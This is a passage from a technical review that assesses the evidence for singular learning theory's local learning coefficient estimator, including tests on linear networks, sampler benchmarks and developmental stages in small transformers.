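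Vaintrob reaches a similar conclusion. He praises the program's experiments and thinks the quantities it measures are sound quantities from statistical physics. The LLC estimate, for example, corresponds to heat capacity and keeps its meaning in systems that singularities don't govern. He wants researchers to stop claiming that singularities explain the results, though he hopes singularities might reappear in a smaller set of variables than the raw weights. If he is right, the tools of developmental interpretability could last even if the theorem that inspired them is irrelevant to large networks.

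### Which predictions the theorems support

The preference for lower-LLC solutions at equal loss has been proved only for the Bayesian learner, though Larsson's result makes it plausible for gradient descent under idealized noise. The related claim that learning moves toward lower loss and higher LLC applies to a training run only if one treats training steps as if they were samples.

The theory of stagewise learning has similar support. Murfet has argued that, for large enough n, the only requirement for a Bayesian transition from one solution to a better one is that the better one have the higher learning coefficient. Researchers can check this condition by estimating both coefficients. The link between Bayesian transitions and the stages of an SGD run is a conjecture, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* states.

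Nothing in Watanabe's work implies that a component's function can be read from its refined LLC, so evidence for any link between them has to come from experiments. The prediction about steering has slightly more theoretical support. Hitchcock and colleagues use an identity that expresses a susceptibility as a covariance over the local posterior, up to a correction of order 1/n, so the calculation is sound for the local Bayesian model. Experiments are still needed to show whether a network retrained on the altered data follows the calculation.

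No theorem covers large pretrained models. They have the most parameters and the messiest losses, and they are the least likely to have reached equilibrium, so the objections of Vaintrob and Skalse apply most strongly to them. The case for the program at that scale therefore has to rest on measurement.

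## Tests against known answers: does the estimator measure the right quantity?

LLC estimates can support the program only if they are accurate, and the simplest check is to run the estimator on models whose exact LLC is known. There are few such models. Finding an exact value requires resolving the singularities of the loss, which means rewriting the loss in new coordinates that make its exponents visible, and nobody knows how to do this for most neural networks. Exact values are known for some shallow models and for quadratic networks, and in 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for linear networks of any depth.

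A deep linear network is a layered network without a nonlinear step, such as a ReLU, between its layers. It multiplies the input by one weight matrix after another, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. Its parameter space is much more complicated than a single matrix's, because many sets of matrices have the same product. For example, multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. There are more ways to change the weights without changing the output wherever the matrices lose rank, meaning that their outputs cover fewer independent directions than their size allows.

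Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among a linear network's perfect solutions from the widths of the layers and the rank of their product. If every layer is 10 units wide and the correct output is always zero, a one-layer network has 100 parameters and λ = 50, as in a regular model. A two-layer network has 200 parameters and λ = 37.5, and a ten-layer network has 1,000 parameters and λ = 27.5. An estimator that in effect counted parameters would return 500 for the ten-layer network. An estimator that relied on curvature would return 0 where all the weights are zero, because the Hessian vanishes there in any linear network with two or more layers. The test can therefore distinguish a correct estimator from either of these.

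### Linear networks with up to 100 million parameters

The first tests of the sampling method, in 2023, recovered the true coefficient only in models with two parameters. Furman and Lau argued in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) that this did not establish the method's accuracy for neural networks of practical size. They ran a much larger test, which Lau and colleagues include in the later version of their paper.

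The researchers generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to about 100 million. Networks in the largest class had 2 to 40 hidden layers, each 500 to 3,000 units wide. Each weight matrix had a 50% chance of having its rank randomly reduced, so that the networks varied in degeneracy. Each network generated its own training set of 100,000 or a million examples, so the researchers knew a perfect solution. The sampler started from that solution and ran for 10,000 to 50,000 steps.

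The estimates follow the theoretical values across the whole range of sizes, including when the sampler starts from a minimum that SGD found, as it has to in practice. On these networks the estimator therefore recovers the values as well as their order. Both papers call the accuracy high, but they show the errors in plots and give no average.

Most size classes have results for 99 or 100 networks, but the 10-million class has 93 and the 100-million class has 54. The researchers attribute the missing runs to limited computing resources and to some chains that diverged. They tuned the sampler once for each size class, not for each network, and a diagnostic of numerical error showed a tail of unstable chains. If the networks whose chains diverged were also the hardest to measure, the remaining results make the estimator look somewhat more accurate than it is.

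Furman and Lau also compared two different quantities. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all perfect solutions, while the sampler measures the LLC at one randomly chosen solution, which could be higher. They expected the two to be close but said they did not know this for certain.

They also ran two tests on nonlinear networks. One compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an older sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step and rejects some steps to correct numerical errors. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two samplers' estimates agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones. This is good evidence that small batches add little error to the estimate, but weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because nobody knows that network's true coefficient and both samplers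 used the same formula at the same temperature.

The other test rescaled the weights of small ReLU networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed constant within statistical error, as the theory requires. But Furman and Lau adjusted the sampler's step size by hand for each group of weights, using the rescaling factor they had chosen, because the steps would otherwise have had to be impractically small. In a real network the weights also differ in scale, and nobody knows the factors in advance.

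Furman and Lau also followed deep linear networks through training from very small initial weights. Such networks learn one independent direction at a time, so their rank rises in steps. The estimated LLC rose at each step as the loss fell. To avoid negative estimates, they replaced the training labels with the network's current outputs, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. The estimate therefore measures the degeneracy of the function the network currently computes instead of the degeneracy of its fit to the data. Furman and Lau note that the loss curve already shows these steps, so the experiment confirms that the estimator responds to a known structural change but doesn't show that it is needed to detect one.

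### Which sampler works best

*From Global to Local*, the 2025 benchmark by Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland, removes the mismatch between the two coefficients. It tests samplers at two kinds of perfect solution. "Special" solutions have the lowest possible LLC, so Aoyagi's formula applies to them exactly. "Generic" solutions are arbitrary, and Hitchcock and Hoogland compute their LLCs by building on a newer result by Lehalleur and Rimányi. This requires solving a series of integer optimization problems that become infeasible for large networks, so the generic tests stop at about 10,000 parameters, while the special ones go up to 100 million.

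The benchmark compares five samplers: plain SGLD; two adaptive versions that rescale each parameter's steps using the recent size of its gradients, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do; SGHMC, which adds momentum; and SGNHT, which adds a thermostat that compensates for gradient noise. Hitchcock and Hoogland scored each sampler by its relative error, how much its estimates varied, and how often it crashed and returned no number. They also counted how many pairs of estimates were in the same order as the true values, since many applications depend only on whether the LLC went up or down.

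Every sampler achieved an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less and better preserved the order of the true values. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version because its failures are obvious. When the step is too large, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above d/2, the theoretical maximum for a model with d parameters, whereas the Adam version degrades gradually, with no clear sign of failure.

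They then estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a four-layer transformer, where the true values are unknown. The RMSProp sampler gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. SGLD also sometimes gave plausible but inaccurate estimates with no sign that anything was wrong.

SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic solutions but consistently too low at special ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated at generic solutions, though with less variance. This complicates Murfet's advice to trust changes in the LLC more than its level. If a network moves to a more degenerate solution during training, SGLD will exaggerate the drop in the LLC because it underestimates more at the new solution.

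No theorem explains why any of these samplers work. Take the loss w⁴ and a downhill step of size η, which moves w to w − 4ηw³. If w² is larger than 1/(2η), the step overshoots zero and lands farther away, and the next step is larger still. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so any such network with two or more layers has regions where this happens, and the published convergence guarantees don't cover it. In practice, a chain that starts near a minimum may never reach those regions. Watanabe's theorem about the estimator doesn't help either, because it assumes that sampling stays within a bounded region, while localization only discourages the chain from moving far away. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

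### Exact values for models with two parameters

In August 2026, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara added a new source of known answers with *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*. They repeat the remark that SGLD estimation has no convergence guarantee, and they give an algorithm that takes a polynomial loss in two parameters and returns the LLC as an exact fraction, without sampling.

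The algorithm uses a diagram called the Newton polygon. It plots each term of the polynomial at the point given by its exponents, so w1²w2⁴ goes at (2, 4). It then shades everything above and to the right of each point and fills in the gaps to make the region convex. The diagonal from the origin enters the shaded region at some point (δ, δ), and in good cases λ = 1/δ. For w1²w2⁴ that point is (4, 4), so λ = 1/4. For w1² + w2² it is (1, 1), so λ = 1.

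This recipe gives the wrong answer for (u + v)². Its terms u², 2uv and v² produce the same region as w1² + w2², which suggests λ = 1, but the true value is 1/2. Changing variables to s = u + v turns the loss into s². The diagonal then meets the region at (2, 2), which gives the correct λ = 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that a suitable change of variables always exists, but the search for it could go on forever. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that a limited number of steps is enough, and that this limit depends only on the polynomial's degree in each variable.

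They tried the algorithm on small polynomial networks, in which each unit raises its input to a fixed power and all the layers share one weight matrix built from two parameters. They also ran SGLD on the same networks. With squaring units the results were:

| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
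| 4 | 1/20 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

SGLD underestimated the true value in all 12 networks with a known answer, including those with cubic and quartic units. It crashed on three larger networks, where the exact algorithm also failed to finish within an hour. SGLD ranked networks correctly as layers were added, but it sometimes ranked networks with different kinds of units in the wrong order when their true values were close. The true values in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 31, but the estimates differ by a factor of about 113, the same kind of exaggeration that the linear benchmark found for SGLD.

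Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used one sampler setting throughout and acknowledge that the estimator is sensitive to this choice. The setting looks too cautious. Each step added noise with variance 10⁻⁵, so over 10,000 steps a parameter would drift only about 0.3 from its start where the loss is flat, while the localization would have let it spread to about 1. The loss near the origin gets flatter with each added layer, so a chain that is too short misses more in deeper networks. The table therefore probably shows how the estimator performs without tuning. That is still useful, because people who apply the method to new networks have no exact values to check their estimates against.

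The algorithm needs a loss that is equivalent to a polynomial, and nobody knows how to construct one for general neural networks. If someone finds a way, researchers could freeze all but two weights of a transformer and check a refined LLC exactly.

### Noise in variance-based estimates

The usual estimator needs the loss at w* as a baseline, which is a problem when w* is not a minimum. In 2019 Imai proposed an alternative that needs no baseline. Under the volume law, the sampled losses have variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance by (nβ)² recovers λ.

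In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) points out a problem with using the variance-based estimator on neural networks. Researchers measure the loss on small batches, and it varies between batches even when the parameters stay fixed. This noise adds to the variance, which the estimator multiplies by (nβ)². In one of Cai's toy models, nβ is 10,000 and the batch noise has a standard deviation of 0.002. Averaged over 64 batches, the noise adds 10⁸ × 0.000004/64 = 6.25 to the estimate. The uncorrected method returned 6.83, while the true λ is 1/2.

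Cai corrects for batch noise by evaluating several fresh batches at each sampled setting. Differences between batches at the same setting can only come from noise, so their variance shows how much to subtract. The corrected estimate was 0.58, close to the 0.55 that Cai calculates for a sampler with that step size. Most published LLC estimates use the mean, where batch noise averages out, so this bias does not affect them.

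Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and applied several estimators to the same sampling runs. The averages were:

| Epoch | Mean-based, baseline at the checkpoint | Mean-based, baseline at the lowest sampled loss | Variance-based, raw | Variance-based, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

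At epoch 40 noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance. Between epochs 40 and 100 the raw figure fell and the corrected figure rose in all five networks, so the correction reverses the trend in late training. But the two mean-based columns also move in opposite directions then. Nobody knows the true value, and at epoch 100 the four methods give estimates from 91 to 559.

The variance-based estimate avoids the baseline problem but is still affected by slope. Cai shows that where a plain slope makes the mean-based estimate negative, it makes the variance-based one positive by exactly the same amount. Early in training, a variance-based estimate therefore reflects slope as well as degeneracy.

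This is a preprint by a single author, who discloses using generative AI for the software and the writing, and to help formulate and check the derivations. The central claim still needs little trust, because a reader can check the 6.25 by hand and the subtraction is a standard technique from the analysis of variance. The MNIST finding is much less secure, since it covers one type of network and the late rise depends on the strength of localization. With the tightest of four settings the corrected estimate rose by only 5.5 on average, and with the loosest the raw estimate rose too. The rise also disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss variation. Someone else would have to repeat the finding on other networks before it could be treated as a fact about training.

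### Choosing the sampler's settings

Step size causes the most trouble. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), a study of networks that generalize long after memorizing their data, reports that SGLD needed tuning before it was numerically stable. Larger networks need smaller steps. In the linear tests, the step size fell from 5×10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2×10⁻⁸ for the largest, and the chains had to be five times longer to compensate.

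Lau and colleagues suggest a check borrowed from MALA, which calculates the probability that an exact sampler would accept each step. They recommend tuning the step size until this probability averages 0.90 to 0.95. They then advise increasing the step size when acceptance is below that range and decreasing it when acceptance is above. This is backwards, because low acceptance means large numerical errors, which smaller steps reduce.

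The chain should be long enough for the sampled losses to climb from their starting value and level off. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a significant underestimate. They also say that extra steps never hurt accuracy, but this is true only while the sampler stays near w*. A longer chain has more time to find a lower loss elsewhere, and shortening the chain is one of their own remedies for negative estimates.

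Smaller steps, shorter chains and stronger localization all make a negative estimate less likely, but they also make the sampler explore less, which biases the result. A negative estimate, as in the first row of Cai's table, is at least a visible sign of error. If the sampler drifts downhill and lowers the estimate but leaves it positive, the error goes unnoticed. Lau and colleagues removed negative and diverging runs by hand in their image classifier experiments, and say these were too rare to change the curves.

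Temperature and localization can distort the estimate even if the sampler is perfect. Cai gives an exact formula for what a perfect sampler would return on the loss w1²w2², whose true coefficient is 1/2. With nβ at about 72,000 and localization strength 1, as in the tests on the larger linear networks, the formula gives 0.43. Halving the gap would require an nβ about 650,000 times larger. With nβ at 22 and localization 100, close to what Hoogland and colleagues used on language models, it gives about 0.002. Localization then holds each parameter within about 0.1 of zero, where this loss is so flat that it barely affects the samples. The distortion would be smaller for steeper losses, but nobody knows whether language models typically have steep losses or flat ones like this.

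### From linear networks to transformers

Tests on linear networks show that a tuned sampler can recover the theory's central quantity in networks of up to 100 million parameters. These were real empirical tests, which the estimator could have failed. Using the estimator on a transformer assumes that its accuracy carries over, and there are specific reasons to doubt this.

Linear networks have the kind of degeneracy that the theory describes. Lau and colleagues built many of theirs from matrices with exactly reduced rank, but Vaintrob's objection was about trained weight matrices, whose singular values decrease gradually. The synthetic data also guaranteed that each network could represent the true function exactly, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable their technical assumptions are for real data. The sampler started at a minimum, but most checkpoints of interest are not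 minima. The language-model measurements used a much higher temperature and a much stronger pull toward the starting point than the linear networks did, so the validation did not cover those settings.

Furman and Lau wrote that the question of whether results for linear networks transfer to nonlinear ones "remains out of reach" until mathematicians derive true values for nonlinear networks. The results for two-parameter models are a small start, and they show large errors at untuned settings. Lau and colleagues therefore treat their estimates for image classifiers as relative, to be compared only between networks measured in the same way.

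Even relative comparisons assume that the estimator's error stays about the same from one checkpoint to the next, but in the benchmark the error varied with degeneracy. A rise or fall in a transformer's estimated LLC therefore needs to be checked against independent evidence from the same network. Researchers can also check whether the sampler stayed in the region where the model's predictions are preserved. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, it left that region.

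## Observing training: developmental stages in small transformers

Researchers have checked whether changes in the LLC coincide with changes in the network, first in a toy network whose LLC they can calculate exactly and then in a few small transformers, the type of network that language models use.

### A toy network that learns polygons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the small network that Elhage and colleagues built to study superposition. The network takes in six features, compresses them to two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six. Each input has exactly one active feature, with a strength between 0 and 1. The network represents each feature by an arrow in the plane and adds a constant, the bias, to each output. In its good solutions, the arrows point to the corners of a regular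 polygon. A pentagon represents five features and leaves the sixth with an arrow of length zero, while a hexagon represents all six.

The network has 18 parameters: two coordinates for each of six arrows, plus six biases. Turning all the arrows by the same angle doesn't change the loss, so a hexagon has 17 directions that affect it, and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In a pentagon, small changes to the sixth arrow and its bias don't affect the loss either, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7.

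| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, with the sixth output stuck at its average value | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The free energy formula can be used with these numbers to predict which solution dominates at each dataset size. In the probability model that Chen and colleagues use, each sample adds half its squared error to the negative log likelihood. Ignoring the smaller terms, the pentagon has the lower free energy up to about 1,000 samples, and the hexagon does after that. The solution in the middle row should never dominate, because its LLC equals the hexagon's and its loss is higher. The exact point of the switch is less certain, because Murfet's warning about the constant term concerned this model. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at different dataset sizes, they found the main switch that the formula predicts.

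They then trained the same network with SGD and estimated the LLC during training. The loss fell in sudden steps, and the estimated LLC jumped up at each one. SGD also paused at the same polygons that dominate the posterior. From this they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that a transition of the Bayesian posterior underlies every sudden transition in training.

This experiment connects Watanabe's formula to gradient descent more closely than any other in the program, because both the losses and the coefficients were calculated. But rising complexity and falling loss also have an older explanation. Theoretical work on deep linear networks attributes their stepwise learning to saddle points, where the loss is flat but falls away in some directions, and gradient descent slows near these points before moving on. Chen and colleagues discuss this work and suggest that SLT could give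 it a firmer basis, but the paired steps in loss and LLC fit either account. Watanabe's theorem also does not apply to this small model's square solutions, because the loss is not analytic there.

### How Hoogland and colleagues find stages

Hoogland and colleagues moved from the toy network to transformers in a study that appeared in 2024, with a journal version in 2025. Their language model has about 3 million parameters and consists of two layers of attention heads. An attention head lets the network draw on earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) while it processes the current one. They trained the model to predict the next token in the Pile, a large public collection of text.

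The second model has about 50,000 parameters and does linear regression. Each training sequence shows it a few inputs with slightly noisy answers, generated by a new linear rule, and the model has to predict the answer to the next input. It can do well only by working out the rule from the examples, an ability known as in-context learning.

Hoogland and colleagues look for stages by first estimating the LLC at each saved checkpoint, with enough localization to keep the estimates stable away from minima. They restart the sampler from the same random seed each time, so that neighbouring checkpoints get the same batches and noise. They then use a Gaussian process to fit a smooth curve through the estimates and compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They define a stage boundary as a point where the slope is zero.

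A rising curve can also pause and then go on rising, and its slope may then get close to zero without reaching it. Hoogland and colleagues accept such a point if the curve is flattest there and its slope falls below a tolerance they set. They say the result depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether they use steps or log steps, and the tolerance.

These choices affect some boundaries more than others. Measuring the slope against log steps multiplies it by the number of steps, so a slope of zero stays zero and the curve's peaks and troughs don't move. The second boundary in the regression model is a peak. The third is a pause between two stages in which the LLC falls, so a stricter tolerance could remove it.

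### Ten stages and their matches

Four boundaries divide each model's curve into five stages. Hoogland and colleagues then looked for changes in structure and behaviour during each stage. LM is the language model and LR is the regression model.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions approach the best possible guess from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model starts to use token positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
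| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form; the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form; in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | from 17,000 | No match |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The model learns the best answer that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | In-context learning appears |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Performance on unusually large inputs gets worse; many weights shrink to zero; the LLC falls |
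| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The shrinkage spreads to earlier layers; the LLC falls |
| LR5 | from 320,000 | No match |

The language model first learned bigram prediction, which means guessing the next token from the current one. By the end of LM1, its predictions were within 0.3 nats (units of information) of the best possible bigram score. In LM2 it learned longer combinations of tokens. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so a word like "Linux" is split into three, and the model has to learn how they go together. Removing the model's information about token positions hurt its predictions only after the boundary at step 900.

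The induction circuit, which continues repeated text, forms during LM3 and LM4. If A B appeared earlier and the current token is A, the circuit predicts B. A previous-token head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds the place where A came before and copies what followed. Hoogland and colleagues scored previous-token heads on random sequences, and induction heads on random sequences that contain a planted repetition. The scores of two first-layer heads rose during LM3 and LM4, and those of two second-layer heads rose during LM4. During LM4 the model also got better at predicting the 500th token of a text relative to the 50th, which indicates that it was using the longer context. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, it got better at predicting the name "Dursley" after its first appearance.

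By the end of LR1, the regression model predicts close to zero for every input, which is the best it can do without using the examples, because the hidden rules average to zero. In LR2 it learns to use the examples. During LR3 and LR4 it keeps improving on typical sequences but gets worse on inputs much larger than usual, and many weights in its normalization layers, which rescale the signal between other layers, shrink towards zero.

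Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this shrinkage explains part of the fall in the LLC. If one dimension of a layer's input is always zero, the weights that multiply it have no effect, and each stops contributing its usual 1/2 to the LLC. In a layer with 64 outputs, this would lower the LLC by 32. But the argument requires the dimension to be exactly zero, and in several layers the weights only become small. This is an example of Vaintrob's objection about exact singularities. Hoogland and colleagues accept the objection, but expect there to be a threshold below which a weight is effectively zero.

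The matches are looser than they appear in the table, because several changes in the models have no stage boundary of their own. Some first-layer heads had already begun to attend to the previous token in LM2. The heads that later formed the induction circuit also began to pass information to each other in that stage, before any change in the model's output. In LR2, the model first got worse on the later examples in a sequence while it improved on the earlier ones, and its gains on the later examples levelled off at about step 23,000.

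### Repeat runs, a one-layer model and curvature

Hoogland and colleagues trained each model five times, varying the initial weights and data order. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, and in three of them LM5 split in two. All five regression models went through the same five stages, with very little variation. The LLC curve is therefore stable across runs in these training setups. But Hoogland and colleagues compared only the loss and LLC curves across these runs, and they describe their interpretations of the stages as specific to the main runs.

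Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model, which cannot form the usual two-layer induction circuit. At step 900, exactly when the two-layer model did, it reached its best bigram score, started to use token positions and began to improve on common sequences. But its LLC estimate dropped between steps 400 and 900, which adds a boundary to the curve, so the change at step 900 falls on the second boundary instead of the first. They did not investigate the drop closely, but they note that it comes before a bump in the loss, as the fall in LM3 does.

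For the regression model, they compared the LLC with the Hessian's trace (the sum of the curvatures in all directions) and its largest eigenvalues (the steepest curvatures). These two statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries. Curvature and the LLC rose together at the start of LR2, but at about step 20,000 curvature began to fall while the LLC kept rising. Both fell in the first part of LR3, and at about step 120,000 curvature began to rise again.

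As the theory leads us to expect, the comparison shows that the LLC is not just another measure of curvature. It is less clear that curvature missed the important changes. Its turn at step 120,000 is close to the boundary at 126,000, which is presumably the one it detected. Its other turn, at about 20,000, is close to the point where progress on later examples levelled off, a real change in behaviour that the LLC plateaus do not mark. The test also doesn't cover every Hessian statistic, since the trace and the largest eigenvalues depend mostly on the steepest directions. Hoogland and colleagues did not report the comparison for the language model.

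### A transformer that sorts lists

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) applied the same approach to a one-layer model with two attention heads. The model receives ten different numbers between 0 and 50 in random order and writes them out sorted. At each step it attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote, and copies it.

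Training had three stages. In the first hundred steps the model learned to sort, and the LLC rose steeply as the loss fell. The loss and the LLC then levelled off while both heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Finally the heads divided the numbers between them, each handling its own ranges, and the loss dropped a little further while the LLC fell. The LLC also fell when Urdshals and Urdshals switched off weight decay, a common training setting that pushes weights towards zero and so favours simpler solutions. Training on a different set of lists led to a different final arrangement of the heads.

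This is a second case in which a lower LLC coincides with a visible simplification of the network. It also shows a limit of the analogy with Bayesian learning. The solution with divided ranges has both a lower loss and a lower LLC than the one with overlapping heads. To leading order, its free energy is therefore lower at every sample size, so a Bayesian learner should never have preferred the overlapping solution. The network presumably passed through that solution because gradient descent found it first. Hoogland and colleagues make a similar point about the stages in their own work where the LLC declines. They would not expect an ideal Bayesian learner to settle on the less degenerate of two equally good solutions in the first place, and they say the difference between Bayesian inference and gradient training may explain these stages.

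The list-sorting study is not fully independent evidence, because one of its two authors was affiliated with Timaeus. The LLC was also not needed to find the stages. The end of the first stage is visible in the loss, and Urdshals and Urdshals date the start of the last stage by a drop in the rank of the matrices that describe each head. That rank is much simpler to calculate than the LLC, but using it requires knowing which matrices to examine. They also interpret a larger LLC as a narrower basin, which Hoogland and colleagues warn against.

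### What the researchers fixed in advance

The language model's stages would be stronger evidence if Hoogland and colleagues had predicted what would change at each boundary. They found the plateaus first and then searched for changes that matched. Software can locate the boundaries without human judgement once someone has chosen the smoothing and the tolerance, but the researchers don't report choosing these settings before seeing the curves.

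The researchers had more freedom in choosing some of these measurements than others. The scores for previous-token heads, induction heads and in-context learning follow a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues, which had already found, in models of the same design, that induction heads form abruptly and that in-context learning improves at the same time. These tests could easily have failed. But the score for common sequences uses a rule of thumb that Hoogland and colleagues devised themselves. The shrinking weights in the regression model are one of several kinds of collapse they found by examining many parts of the network.

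Failures are also hard to define. Hoogland and colleagues say that a stage with no matching structural change, such as LM5 or LR5, may contain changes that their measurements miss. They also expect only large changes to produce a plateau, so a structural change without a stage boundary doesn't count against the method. Both points are reasonable, but together they leave close timing between stages and structural changes as the only real test. LM3 and LM4 do well on it because the whole induction circuit forms between steps 6,500 and 17,000. LR2 does badly because it lasts from step 1,000 to step 40,000, and a window that wide would contain many changes by chance.

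### Cheaper signals

Finding a stage boundary doesn't require an LLC estimate when the boundary is obvious in the loss curve. Hoogland and colleagues say the first two boundaries in the regression model are clearly visible in the loss. If the third can be found from curvature, the LLC adds only the fourth, which begins a stage with no matching change in the model.

The language model gives the LLC more to do, since its boundaries are not so clear in the loss. But the formation of induction heads does leave a small bump there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of interpretability research, point out. The review describes several other ways to detect such changes:

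- The in-context learning score needs only two losses at each checkpoint, but someone must first decide to look for in-context learning.
- Chang and colleagues followed the loss on a million individual tokens in five training runs and found sudden changes that recur at consistent points.
- A method called POLCA groups training examples whose losses change together, and recovers abruptly learned concepts that leave no mark on the overall loss.
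- Hu and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers unseen states, to a set of training measurements and divided the run into phases.

Hoogland and colleagues argue that the LLC can detect a change without anyone knowing in advance what kind of structure to expect. That is an advantage over the in-context learning score, but POLCA and the hidden Markov model don't need a known mechanism either. Nobody has yet compared these methods with the LLC on the same checkpoints to see which finds the known structures with the fewest false alarms. Compute is less of an obstacle than it first appeared. For the repeat runs of the language model, Hoogland and colleagues used fewer sampling chains, and the estimates took about 2 hours per run on a TPU, Google's AI chip, instead of about 200 GPU hours.

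### Sharp changes from smooth parts

Even a boundary that matches an abrupt change in behaviour might not mark an abrupt change inside the network. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using two-layer attention-only transformers. Each sequence contains two handwritten characters with random labels, then a third character that belongs with one of them, and the network has to give the third character's label. At first the loss stayed on a plateau where the network guessed between the two labels. Then it dropped suddenly to almost zero, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

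All the second-layer heads behaved like induction heads to some extent, and their contributions added up. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and so did the network without it. Singh and colleagues then retrained the network while holding chosen internal signals at fixed values, so they could watch one part develop at a time. They identified three subcircuits that develop smoothly, and think the interaction between them may cause the sudden drop in the loss. Earlier work had mostly treated the third subcircuit, which copies the label to the output, as easy.

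This could happen if, for example, a correct answer depends on the product of three strengths that all grow steadily from 0 to 1. The product is under 0.03 when each strength is 0.3, about 0.22 when each is 0.6, and about 0.73 when each is 0.9. Its curve looks flat and then climbs quickly, although each strength grows at a constant rate.

Barez and colleagues conclude from this work that a sharp change in a coarse measurement doesn't help identify the component responsible. They attribute the sharpness to the combined effect of many heads, but a plain sum of gradual contributions would be gradual, so the interaction that Singh and colleagues propose is a better explanation.

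In the Bayesian picture, an LLC plateau is a period when the network stays near one solution before moving to another. If the parts of the induction circuit grow smoothly, the total LLC could still plateau and rise without any such move. Hoogland and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expected changes in larger models to be more gradual than in toy networks. Their data point the same way, because the heads of the induction circuit started to interact in stage LM2, well before the circuit worked. The LLC can still be used to detect changes, but the result that the parts grow smoothly weakens the claim that a stage boundary is a phase transition.

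Some sharp changes do seem to be real switches. The evidence here comes from physicists and computer scientists with no stated connection to the program. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) develops a Bayesian theory of a single attention head that has to copy the previous token, which is the first half of an induction circuit. The theory describes the head with two numbers, one for how strongly it attends to all tokens equally and one for how strongly it attends to the previous token. For softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use, the posterior has two separate peaks. At about 300 training examples, the peak for the copying pattern overtakes the other and the loss drops abruptly. For a simplified linear attention, the theory predicts that copying develops gradually. Lavie and colleagues confirmed the transition both by Bayesian sampling and by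 ordinary training with Adam.

This is good support for the idea behind the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, since the theory predicted the kind of transition seen in the trained networks. It gives less support to SLT in particular, because the theory behind the prediction is about attention patterns and doesn't rely on the LLC. That theory assumes very wide networks and very noisy answers, and its transition happens as the amount of data grows rather than over training. Like Vaintrob's mean field example, it explains a learned structure using statistical physics, without singularities.

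### The standing of prediction 2

Together, these studies justify a limited version of the second prediction. In small transformers, plateaus in the estimated LLC often coincide with changes in structure or behaviour. For the induction circuit, the coincidence is close and recurs in independent runs, at least in the LLC curve. Hoogland and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they have not shown that degeneracy causes the changes. Nearly all the evidence comes from Timaeus, Murfet's group in Melbourne or their collaborators. The outside work relates to the general idea of Bayesian transitions or to induction heads, but does not test the plateau method.

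Barez and colleagues describe the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective, because researchers detect transitions after training and match them to events they already know about. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened, though Barez and colleagues say much the same of nearly all early-warning signals in interpretability. This is a serious limitation for alignment, because a warning about a dangerous capability is useful only if it comes while the capability is still forming.

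Researchers could run a stricter test without a larger model by fixing the smoothing, the tolerance and the list of structural measurements on one training run, writing down which measurement should change in which stage, and then checking the predictions on new runs with a different architecture or dataset. The regression model would be a good place to start, because its LLC curve varies so little between runs that a wrong prediction would be hard to dismiss as noise.

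## Changing training: experiments that alter the optimizer, the data or the task

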